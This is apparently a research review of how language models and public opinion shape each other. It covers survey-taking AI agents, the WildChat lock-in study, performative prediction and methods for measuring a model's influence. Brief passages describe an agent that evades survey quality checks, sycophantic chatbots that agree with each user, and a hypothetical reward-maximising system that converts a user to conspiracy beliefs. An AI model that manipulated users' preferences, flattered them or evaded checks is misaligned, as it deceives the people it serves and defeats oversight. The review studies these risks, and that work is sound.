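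Agents that complete whole surveys are much rarer. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their check for AI agents flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models.

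These low rates are disputed. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had built an agent that passed 99.8% of the usual data-quality checks, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, he said that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its detector. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, object that Westwood has not released his agent's code.

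The low rates may not last either. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents on one survey. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all of them. Mercer (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, similarly reports that no single method reliably removes bogus respondents in general.

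Opt-in polls, which anyone can join, are more exposed than panels recruited by random sampling, such as Pew's American Trends Panel. Most of the calibration methods described earlier use data from these panels. Panel members could still ask a chatbot what to answer, but the estimates above don't show how many do.

### The one direct test

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu, He and colleagues, is the only study so far that looks for the whole loop in real use. It also contains a theorem and simulations about how a loop could entrench false beliefs. To look for the loop, they used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over about a year. They reasoned that if each new version learns from people whom the previous one influenced, users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up when a new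 version arrives.

The study excluded 97,809 of its 837,989 conversations because they looked like automated use. A language model then listed the concepts in each remaining conversation, such as "climate change" or "government", and a clustering program arranged all 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad categories near the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, which the study calls "value-laden".

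Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages are in the tree. The program finds the smallest branch that contains both. A large branch means the concepts have little in common. The score runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when every pair is unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held a thousand concepts.

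The score is very sensitive to repetition. In the same tree, if one pair in 1,000 consisted of the same concept twice and all other pairs were unrelated, the score would already be 0.5. With two such pairs, it would be 0.45. The score could therefore fall noticeably because a few more people asked about one popular subject, even if everyone else's messages stayed just as varied.

The researchers tested the effect of new versions with a regression kink design, which compares the slope of a trend just before and just after a known date. If a new version speeds up the loss of diversity, the trend in diversity should bend downwards when the website switches to it. Most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually and shouldn't bend the trend on that day. The researchers could run this test for three switches, two between versions of GPT-3.5 and one between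 versions of GPT-4.

Over the year as a whole, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. People may have moved different kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues say this wouldn't explain why the gap between the models remained so large for value-laden concepts.

The switches fit the hypothesis better. On the main measure, the trend had a statistically significant downward bend at all three. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures that the researchers tried gave a significant drop.

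They also followed individual heavy users to check whether the same people's messages became less varied after each update, or whether different people had arrived. This regression controlled for the user's identity, the date, the language and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant:

| How the researchers measured diversity | Last GPT-3.5 switch | Same user, after each update |
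|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | Fell (p < 0.05) | Fell (p = 0.07) |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts | Fell (p < 0.05) | Fell (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage diversity, automated use removed | Fell (p = 0.15) | Fell (p = 0.35) |
| Depth in the tree at which two concepts meet | Fell (p = 0.41) | Fell (p = 0.98) |
| Spread of messages over topics | Rose (p = 0.06) | Fell (p = 0.035) |
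| Difference in topics between conversations | Fell (p = 0.63) | Fell (p = 0.03) |

All six estimates are negative, but they use the same collection of conversations, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. The estimate for the main measure comes from only 181 users.

### Why it doesn't show a loop

Qiu and colleagues did not observe the new versions' training data. They assume that OpenAI trained each version on newer data from people similar to WildChat's users, but the company has not published the data it used. A new version could also make messages more alike without learning anything from users. If OpenAI had only sharpened the model's answers, users might ask more similar follow-up questions, and the trend would change when the new version was released even though the return link played no part.

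The study also measures what people wrote about rather than what they believe. Someone might mention a religion because she is writing a school essay about it. Like embedding scores, lineage diversity can miss disagreement, for instance between users who argue for and against abortion rights. During an election campaign, messages could converge on one subject while opinions about it moved further apart.

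A switch to a new version can also change who uses the model and what for, because the new version may be better at some tasks. The researchers' check on individual users deals with some of this, but the same user may bring different tasks to a better model. GPT-4 data are also missing for four months of the year. The researchers call their evidence "early-stage" and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

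WildChat probably has self-selection bias, though they describe it as free of any. Its users chose this website over ChatGPT itself and probably differ from ordinary users.

No replication or rebuttal of the WildChat analysis seems to have appeared by October 2026. Newer experiments study loops in small groups, with mixed results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one in which networks of AI systems that revised one another's stories lost diversity, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Another experiment found preliminary signs that opinions ended up less polarized in mixed networks. The paper's own experiment feeds a group's choices back to the group as recommendations but doesn't retrain the model, so it doesn't test the return link either.

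### What data would settle it

A convincing test would need to measure people's beliefs before and after they used a model, and whether their conversations changed the next model. Pollsters can measure beliefs by surveying the same people repeatedly, including some who don't use chatbots. Only developers know which conversations and ratings went into each version. They also decide who gets a new version first, so they could choose those users at random.

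Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own chatbots. A developer could give a new version to one random group of users, keep another group on the old version, and survey both for several months. It could then train two successors that differ only in which group's conversations they learned from. If the successor trained on the first group's conversations expressed the new version's views more often than the other did, that would be direct evidence of the return link. The developer would also have to confirm that the users' own opinions had changed, since a successor might learn those views from the new version's replies in the logs.

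The surveys would have to be large. Detecting a rise in support from 60% to 62% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 9,400 people in each group. That is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users but a large one for an academic team.

Outside researchers could use a browser extension, proposed by Qiu and colleagues, that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. It could show how the answers change people over months of ordinary use, but not whether the next model learns from those changes, because the developer would still control the training data.

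## Does the loop make it harder for a society to change its mind?

A model that matches public opinion exactly slows a change of opinion but doesn't stop it. A change can stall completely if the model exaggerates the majority view and people rely heavily on the model, or if people and the model keep mistaking each other's repetitions for new evidence. The measured influence of chatbots is well below the level at which exaggeration would stall a change, and nobody has shown the second process in a real population.

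A society needs three things to change its mind. Minority views have to survive, because somebody must hold the new view before it is popular. Opinion has to follow new evidence. Once most people have changed their minds, the new majority has to become visible reasonably soon. A society can manage one of these and fail at another. For example, if everyone responded correctly to evidence but nobody held unpopular views, there might be nobody looking for the evidence.

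### Do minority views survive?

Suppose 5% of the public holds some view. A calibrated model gives it in one answer in 20. A model that sharpens by squaring each share and rescaling, as in the earlier illustrations, gives it in about one answer in 360. If 20 students in a class each ask once, the chance that at least one of them hears the view is 64% with the calibrated model and 5% with the sharpened one.

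Repeated retraining widens the difference. With a calibrated model, the expected share of people who express the view stays at 5%. With the sharpened model and λ = 0.3, it falls to 3.5% if people keep returning to their own views. If they keep the opinions they pick up, the share shrinks by almost a third each round, to about 0.15% after ten rounds.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons to care whether a society can change its mind in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one leaves out. Even if it is wrong, people who never have to answer it forget the grounds for their own view and hold that view as a prejudice. Mill also thought that people should hear the opposing case from those who believe it, and that if either side deserves extra encouragement, it is the minority. Calibration falls short of that standard because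 it gives a view held by 5% of people only 5% of the answers.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, uses a model to show how a lack of dissent can lead a group to the wrong answer. In the model, researchers choose between two treatments, try the one they think is better, and share the results with their contacts. If everyone sees everyone's results, a few unlucky trials can persuade the whole community to drop the better treatment, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but reach the right answer more often, because someone is still trying the treatment that others have dropped.

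Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. The diversity has to be temporary, though, because a community that never agrees keeps giving some patients the worse treatment.

A language model that everybody consults resembles Zollman's fully connected community, since it can carry the same early results to everyone. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that fewer connections help only when learning is difficult, for instance when studies are small or the two treatments are nearly equally effective. Many policy questions are probably difficult in this way.

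A surviving minority can sometimes overturn a majority. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Pairs of participants repeatedly named a picture and earned money when they chose the same name. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The other participants adopted the new name only when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more.

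A view held by 5% of people would therefore have to grow fivefold before it could win in this way. On average, a calibrated model wouldn't hold it back, but a sharpened one would shrink its share in every round. The threshold for political opinions may be quite different, though, because the participants were paid to match each other, and people have less reason to match on a question of fact or morality.

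### Does opinion follow new evidence?

People can ignore new evidence because they have become too confident in what they already believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which also contains the WildChat analysis, has a theorem about how people and a model could together produce this overconfidence.

In Qiu and colleagues' theorem, N − 1 people and one model all estimate the same unknown number, such as how many minutes a city-centre charge saves the average commuter. Everybody takes a noisy measurement each round. Each person has a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements, and an aggregate belief, which also includes the model's output. People report their aggregate beliefs to the model, which combines them and returns the result.

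When people or the model combine beliefs, they give more weight to confident ones. They first multiply the confidence of the other's belief by a trust factor, which is τ₁ for the model's trust in each person and τ₂ for each person's trust in the model. A factor of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and 0.1 means dividing its confidence by ten.

The loop counts the same information more than once. A person treats the model's answer as independent information, although it already contains her own last report, and the model then treats her next report as independent, although it contains the model's last answer. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)τ₁τ₂, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. Beliefs converge on the truth if this product is 1 or less. Above 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the new evidence and beliefs fail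 to converge on the truth. With N = 100 people, this happens when the trust factors τ₁ and τ₂ are both slightly above 0.1.

The printed theorem appears to refer to the wrong quantity when it states that the private estimate fails to converge. That estimate is an average of a person's own independent measurements, so it converges on the truth whatever the model does. The theorem should presumably refer to the aggregate belief instead, because the proof in the appendix tracks that belief's error.

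Even in the corrected version, a belief that fails to converge on the truth may still end up very close to it. The earliest measurements have gone round the loop most often, so they count most, and the group ends up relying on a limited amount of early evidence. With a product of 1.1, the equations give a final belief about as accurate as a plain average of 42 rounds of measurements. For 100 people that is 4,200 measurements, so the error would usually be tiny.

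The loop does more damage if the truth changes, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the charge saves six minutes for the first 20 rounds and then, as traffic grows, only three. With a product of 1.1, the same equations predict that belief will settle at about 4.8 minutes, however long people go on measuring. A plain average of all the measurements would be 4.5 minutes after 20 rounds at the new value and 3.3 after 180, and would keep approaching three.

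### Why one loop forgets and the other doesn't

Hardt's recursion, by contrast, takes an average in which the stable signal has the same weight in every round, so early errors fade. In the lock-in model, confidence accumulates, so the weight of each new measurement shrinks towards zero.

Fitting a model to opinion shares averages people's views. The target is the same whether 60% of 1,000 people say yes or 60% of a million do, so having more people repeat a view adds no confidence if its share stays the same. In the theorem's terms, the model's trust in each person would be about 1/(N − 1), and the product would reduce to τ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

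People might still grow more confident even if the model doesn't. Someone who hears the same claim from a chatbot, a colleague and a blog may count three sources, although the colleague and the blogger got it from the chatbot. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research has found that people tend to overlook such overlaps.

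Huang and colleagues trained two small language models to avoid the same mistake. Each prompt contained several reports about a yes-or-no question and stated which reports introduced an observation and which repeated one. The training rewarded a model for keeping its answer unchanged after a repetition and for updating it by the correct amount after a new observation. With ordinary training, eight repetitions moved the models by about one unit of log-odds, enough to take a belief from 50% to 73%. With the new training, the shift was about a tenth of that, enough to reach 52% or 53%. The models still responded to new evidence, and their error on the main test of such updates fell by 41% to 44%.

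In the lock-in model, a loop amplifies itself only if double counting happens in both directions, so correcting one side would in principle be enough to stop the amplification. But the test used synthetic reports that listed their origins, and most claims reach a chatbot without that information.

### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated lock-in with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent began with an opinion on a post from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, each agent consulted an "authority" (the same model with access to the group's opinions) and then revised its own opinion. Another model scored the opinions from 0 to 1. On all four topics the group ended near 0.1 or near 0.9, and the researchers report the same pattern in eight runs. In the run they show in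 most detail, the agents started in two camps and nearly all ended close to 0.9.

The prompts encouraged this outcome. They described the authority as having expertise, specified how much the agents trusted it, and instructed the agents to give an unambiguous stance in under ten words without calling the issue complex. The agents received no new evidence during the runs, so the simulation shows that they converged but can't show whether they would resist evidence. The researchers say they want to add such evidence in future versions.

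Other work with populations of AI agents comes closer to testing resistance to change. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that dislodging an established belief is harder than preventing it. Agents adopt a belief more readily when it fits what they already believe, but a simple prior instruction could make them accept almost anything or nothing. The effect may therefore depend heavily on how a researcher configures the agents.

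*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) proves that if agents become a little more confident in a false claim every time they interact, the population ends up certain of it from any starting point. With a gain of two percentage points per round, a group that starts out 5% confident reaches 100% after 48 rounds. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the gain never stops. These results don't describe people, who also get information from their own lives.

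### How quickly does a new majority show up?

Suppose innate support for a policy falls from 60% to 30% because its drawbacks have become clear, and the developer keeps retraining the model. In Hardt's recursion, the model's yes rate after t rounds is 30 + 30 × λᵗ. With λ = 0.5, the calibrated model answers yes 34% of the time after three rounds. With λ = 0.9, it still answers yes 52% of the time, although 70% of people would say no if they had never used the model.

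The delay is longer if the developer keeps the old data. Suppose λ = 0.3, the training pool holds ten rounds of data from before the change, and each new round adds one more. The model would need eight rounds to fall below 50%. If it trained only on the newest data, it would fall to 39% after one round.

Sharpening can turn the delay into something permanent. The table shows the share of the public that expresses support, if people's own views return in every round with a weight of 1 − λ:

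| Model | λ | Before the change | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.5 | 60% | 45% | 34% | 30% |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 60% | 57% | 52% | 30% |
| Sharpened | 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| Sharpened | 0.9 | 96% | 93% | 92% | 92% |

In the last row, innate support has halved, but almost everybody still says yes. The model is calibrated to a large majority for yes, exaggerates it, and so keeps it in place. Opinion locks in here even though no evidence is counted twice. With this sharpening rule, that happens only if λ is above about 0.73. The persuasion experiments suggested a λ of about 0.26 at most, though nobody knows the figure for years of daily use. At λ = 0.5, the majority does switch, and the model then exaggerates the new one.

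Some evidence suggests that existing models lag behind changes in opinion. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 cases in which surveys asked the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to state the distribution of answers for each year. Canadian attitudes to abortion, for example, changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave similar distributions for both years.

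Where opinion had changed more than slightly between the two survey years, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of cases. The models got the direction of larger changes right but underestimated their size. Saha and colleagues found this even after removing the quarter of questions on which each model's knowledge was worst.

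A heavily sharpened model would also miss many of the opinion shifts in their survey data. In 68.2% of the cases where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. A model that always gave the most common answer would have shown no change.

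These models were describing other people's opinions in named years. A model can do that poorly and still be reasonably up to date, so the results don't measure how soon a new model adopts a new majority's view. The evidence on that question is more reassuring. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' opinions match the latest wave of surveys better than earlier waves, possibly because the people who rate models' answers during training hold current opinions.

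### Would faster retraining help?

Frequent retraining shortens the delay in calendar time, but it can tie the model too closely to what people currently say to one another. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied this trade-off with a version of DeGroot's averaging model. Everyone starts with one independent, imperfect observation of the truth. An AI system learns from the population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to everyone. The best possible consensus would weight all the observations equally.

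For example, suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and any two people are four times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. Without the AI, the majority's observations determine 75% of the final consensus instead of 67%. Now add an AI that gives every person equal weight in its training. In the fast version, 90% of each update comes from people's current beliefs and 10% from the AI's previous output, and in the slow version it is the reverse. Their formula gives these values for the majority's weight in the consensus:

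| How much people rely on the AI | Fast updating | Slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, λ = 0.5 | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| Majority λ = 0.05, minority λ = 0.9 | 77.6% | 71.3% |

In the first row, the AI brings the consensus closer to the ideal 67% at either speed. In the second, the slow AI still helps, but the fast AI does worse than no AI because the minority has largely replaced its own conversations with a summary that the majority dominates. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a range of more segregated societies. If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve learning for every pattern of contact and reliance in that range, but if it updates fast enough, essentially none do.

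Slow updating looks good in this model partly because people receive all their information at the start, so there is no later information for a slow AI to lag behind. In a society where the facts change, the same slowness would cause the delays in the earlier examples. A developer would have to weigh the two problems, and the model can't show how because it includes only one of them.

Sharpening looks harmful in this model too. When both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, learning always gets worse if the majority receives more than 80% of the training weight. Squaring the two groups' shares and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the majority exactly 80%, so any stronger sharpening would exceed that threshold.

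### How a model could help a society change its mind

The loop can also spread a change of mind if the model brings in information that people don't already have. Qiu and colleagues say that human fact-checking and the abilities that models acquire independently of people both work against lock-in, but that nobody knows how these two forces interact with the loop.

Conversations with a chatbot can shift even stubborn beliefs towards the evidence. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later. People who believe in conspiracy theories are thought to be especially hard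 to move with facts, so this result strongly suggests that a model can help people follow the evidence.

The model in that experiment wasn't calibrated to the participants, however. A perfectly calibrated model can't move a population's opinion toward new evidence, because on average it leaves opinion where it is. Suppose 60% of people support a policy, but only 30% would if they knew about a new study. A calibrated model would leave support at 60%. If a fifth of its answers instead reflected the views people would hold if they knew about the study, with λ = 0.3, and people kept returning to their old views, support would settle at 57.6%. If people kept what they learned, support would fall below 50% after seven rounds and gradually approach 30%.

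The persistence that preserves a model's errors also lets evidence build up. Whether persistence is good or bad for a society depends on what the model adds to public discussion, and a calibrated model adds little besides the public's own opinions. Its answers can still include arguments and facts that a particular user hasn't seen.

A model can keep minority views in circulation in places where nobody holds them. In a town where everyone agrees, people rarely hear the other side from a neighbour. If 1,000 residents each asked a calibrated model about a question on which 5% of the country disagrees with them, about 50 would hear the dissenting view. With a sharpened model, about three would. The table from Acemoglu and colleagues also shows a benefit for minorities. Without an AI, the observations of the smaller group, a third of the population, had a weight of 25% in the consensus. With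 a slow AI that gave everyone equal weight, this rose to between 29% and 32.5%.

In their model, when people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority extra weight in training improves learning at moderate levels of segregation but worsens it at low and high levels. In a well-mixed society the extra weight overcorrects, and in a highly segregated one the groups have too little contact to keep the AI's summary in check.

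A model could also reveal that a society has already changed its mind. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants because of social pressure. If enough people do this, a norm that most of them privately reject can survive, because each person sees only that the others comply. Such a norm can collapse quickly, because every person who speaks up makes it safer for the next one. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of the communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

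Suppose 70 of 100 people privately oppose a rule. Five always say so, and the other 65 would speak up only if they thought at least 20% of people agreed with them. Open opposition stays at 5% indefinitely. If someone they trusted told them that 70% were opposed, all 65 would speak up.

An experiment in Saudi Arabia suggests that this can work in practice. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups from the same neighbourhoods, whether women should be able to work outside the home and how many others in their group would agree. About 87% privately agreed, but most underestimated how many others did.

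The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Several months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The difference in how many wives had found work was small and not statistically significant.

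A chatbot could give millions of people the kind of figure that these men received. It would have to state the share of people who hold an opinion, since a single answer doesn't show how common the opinion is, and it would need accurate data on what people think in private. In Kuran's example, a model fitted to public statements would put opposition at 5% and help to keep the rule in place, while one fitted to an anonymous survey would put it at 70%. People may be franker with a chatbot than in posts under their real names, but it is uncertain how much they hide from a company that stores what they type.

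People may also learn that others privately share a view that the norm discouraged for good reason. In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin found that Americans were more willing to publicly support an anti-immigrant organisation after learning that Donald Trump was popular in their state. Accurate information about opinion makes it easier for a society to act on the views its members already hold, whether or not those views are right.

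The figure also has to be current. The Saudi men learned the answers that the rest of their group had given a few minutes earlier. A chatbot that behaved like the models in *ChronoCulture* might report a distribution years out of date, and so lead people to think a norm still had support that it had lost.

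## Which opinions should a model match, and can its influence be measured?

A developer can match a model to the opinions people held before they used it, the opinions they hold now, or the opinions they would hold after studying the question. Each choice has a serious drawback. Current opinion is the easiest to measure, but it already reflects any influence the model has had. A developer could estimate that influence by recording which answer each user happened to receive and surveying them later, but nobody seems to have published such a study of opinions.

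Researchers have mostly asked whose opinions a model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts studies by reference population, such as a country or region, a demographic subgroup, or the whole population. Once a model can change the opinions of the people it is fitted to, developers also have to decide when to measure those opinions and whether those people should already have used the model.

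### Before, now or after deliberation

Suppose 60% of a city's residents supported a charge for driving into the centre before an assistant was first released, and 66% support it now. Suppose also that 45% of a random sample of residents would support it after spending a weekend studying the proposal.

A model fixed at 60% can't drift towards its own output, but it also can't follow a real change of opinion. If innate support later fell to 30% because the charge had failed to reduce traffic, a regularly refitted model would eventually reach 30%. The fixed model would keep expressed support at 45% indefinitely with λ = 0.5 (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60), and at 57% with λ = 0.9.

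A model fitted to the current 66% follows real changes, but it also preserves any part of the six-point rise that its predecessor caused. The poll doesn't show how large that part is.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to estimate the third figure. *Considered Opinions*, a study of these polls in Britain, explains that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, however little thought it has given the issue, while a deliberative poll shows what the public would think with more information and effort. *What is Deliberative Polling?*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the procedure. Pollsters first question a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and political leaders. At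 the end, they answer the original questions again.

A model fitted to the final answers would favour the views that informed citizens reach. With λ = 0.3 and residents who keep the opinions they pick up, it would move support for the charge from 66% to 59.7% in one round. This is deliberate steering, and it is defensible only if residents accept the deliberation as fair, including the choice of briefing materials and experts. The participants changed their minds by learning about the issue, whereas a user might just copy the conclusion.

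Deliberative polls also cover few questions. The Stanford lab has run more than 150 of them, but *DeliberationBench*, which compared their results with the effects of chatbots, used only 65 proposals from four polls, while GlobalOpinionQA has thousands of questions. *DeliberationBench* left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed within a few years of the last poll.

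They also advise against using deliberative polls as a training target, since a model could produce the same change of opinion in a quite different way. In their own data, chatbot conversations moved average opinion in roughly the same direction as deliberation did, but the two had different effects on disagreement. On US political questions, scored from 0 to 10, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and didn't measurably change after the chatbot conversations. The spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly with the chatbots, although the rise was not significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). The researchers suspect chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but didn't test this.

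Flattery of this kind could make any of the three targets meaningless. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model can match a population overall while agreeing with each user. If 600 of 1,000 users support the charge and 400 oppose it, a model that always agrees with the person it is talking to says yes in 60% of conversations. It is then perfectly calibrated even though no user hears the other side. To detect this, a developer has to measure the model's answers to supporters and opponents separately.

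### When a system can change its own target

The problem extends beyond opinion polls. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that developers usually train AI systems to satisfy preferences they treat as fixed, although people's preferences change and the systems can help change them.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them now, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who does. If the system's objective is Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one +100, so when the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but the same rule would harm a man who already believed in conspiracy theories, because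 if he later lost interest, the best strategy would be to convert him back.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Four of them correspond closely to possible targets for a model of public opinion:

| Whose judgement counts | Corresponding target opinion | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Before using the model | Holds people to views they might have given up |
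| The person at each moment | Now | Can reward a system for changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Today's opinion among people the model hasn't affected | Gives up any improvement the system could bring |
| A version of the person chosen as the right one | After deliberation | Somebody has to choose that version |

The most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person, including those they could become, prefers the result to having no system. In Bob's case, this means doing nothing. The same is probably true for most political questions, because supporters and opponents of the charge would rarely both approve of a change toward the other's view. Carroll and colleagues found flaws in all eight objectives and suspect that no definitive answer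 exists.

Refitting a model to polls doesn't by itself reward it for changing people's opinions. That incentive appears if the developer also trains the model for users' long-run satisfaction, or compares versions by how far their answers are from polls taken after release.

The second practice amounts to searching for the performatively optimal model, which can lower its error by making people easier to predict. Suppose two versions both match their users' opinions exactly, but the first leaves the public split 60/40 and the second moves it to 90/10. The average cross-entropy loss on individual answers is 0.673 for the first and 0.325 for the second, although both describe their publics equally well.

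Measuring only the distance between the model's shares and the public's would remove this reward, but both versions would then score zero. The developer would have no reason to prefer the version that did not change public opinion, so they would still need a separate measure of influence.

### Recovering λ from three versions

Hardt shows how to calculate a model's influence from three successive versions, without an experiment. In his recursion, each retraining multiplies the change from one version to the next by λ. In the earlier illustration, with an innate share of 60% and λ = 0.3, the first three versions said yes 80%, 66% and 61.8% of the time. The changes are −14 and −4.2 points, and −4.2 / −14 = 0.3. With λ known, the first two versions give the stable share, (66 − 0.3 × 80) / 0.7 = 60%. The developer could then skip the remaining rounds and release a model at 60%.

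With many questions, the developer multiplies the two changes on each question, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared changes in the model's answers. This works only if the model's answers changed, which they might not have if the first version already matched the public.

The calculation fails if opinion drifts for other reasons. Suppose a critical news report lowers innate support from 60% to 55% during the second round. The third version then answers yes 58.3% of the time instead of 61.8%, and the estimate becomes −7.7 / −14 = 0.55, almost twice the true influence. If innate support had risen to 65% instead, the estimate would have been 0.05. Hardt shows that in both cases the change from the second version to the third contains both the model's influence and the drift, which can't be separated using the three versions alone. Drifts in different directions may partly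 cancel out across many questions, but a general swing in public mood may not.

People's memory is a worse problem because it can hide the model's influence completely. If people keep the opinions they pick up, the three versions answer yes 80%, 66% and 66% of the time. Because the second and third versions give the same result, the method gives λ = 0 and a stable share of 66%, although the model has moved opinion by six points.

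With 1,000 respondents per poll, polling error would also give the estimate of 0.3 on one question a margin of error of about 0.35 either way. The method works better for systems with large, frequent measurements and a steady environment than for public opinion.

### Using the randomness in the answers

Drift distorts the estimate less if the developer compares people who received different answers at the same time. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when records of past predictions are enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes. It assumes that a prediction affects a person's outcome but not the characteristics the model used to make the prediction.

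If a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, its effect generally can't be measured from the records. Suppose an assistant tells every car commuter that the charge is a bad idea, and most car commuters oppose it. They might oppose it because of the assistant or because they drive to work, and the data can't separate these explanations because every car commuter received the same answer. The effect becomes measurable if the predictions contain some randomness and the system records which prediction each person received. The researchers identify two other cases in which it can be measured. In one, predictions come in distinct steps while people's characteristics vary smoothly, so similar people on either side of a step can be compared. In the other, the predictive model is more complex than the relationship it predicts.

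A calibrated language model already randomizes which answer each user gets, because it samples its answers at random. If 1,000 users ask about the charge, about 600 get a yes and 400 get a no. Suppose the developer surveys them a month later and finds 62% support among those who got a yes and 56% among those who got a no. The answer made a difference of six points. If expressed opinion is a weighted average of a person's own view and the model's answer, then λ, the weight on the model's answer, is 0.06.

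Sharpening makes this measurement much harder. If the model answers 60/40, detecting a six-point difference with an 80% chance of success takes about 2,200 users. If it answers 98/2, it takes about 27,000, because so few users get the minority answer. If it always gives the same answer, there are no two groups to compare.

The model's answer must also be independent of the user's own view. A model that flatters users answers yes to supporters, so the users who got a yes would already have differed from those who got a no. Later answers depend on what the user has said, so the first answer is the best one to study. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested their conditions on data but not on conversations or political opinions.

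### Experiments without the company's help

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's records, but they can change what volunteers see in their browsers. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random in the background, imitating changes to the search engine's algorithm. They observed how the arrangement affected clicks.

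*Performative Power* (2022) introduced the concept of performative power, the average amount by which a company could change its users' behaviour with the most effective action open to it. Testing any single action therefore gives a lower bound on the company's performative power. For example, the paper used an older study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 21%.

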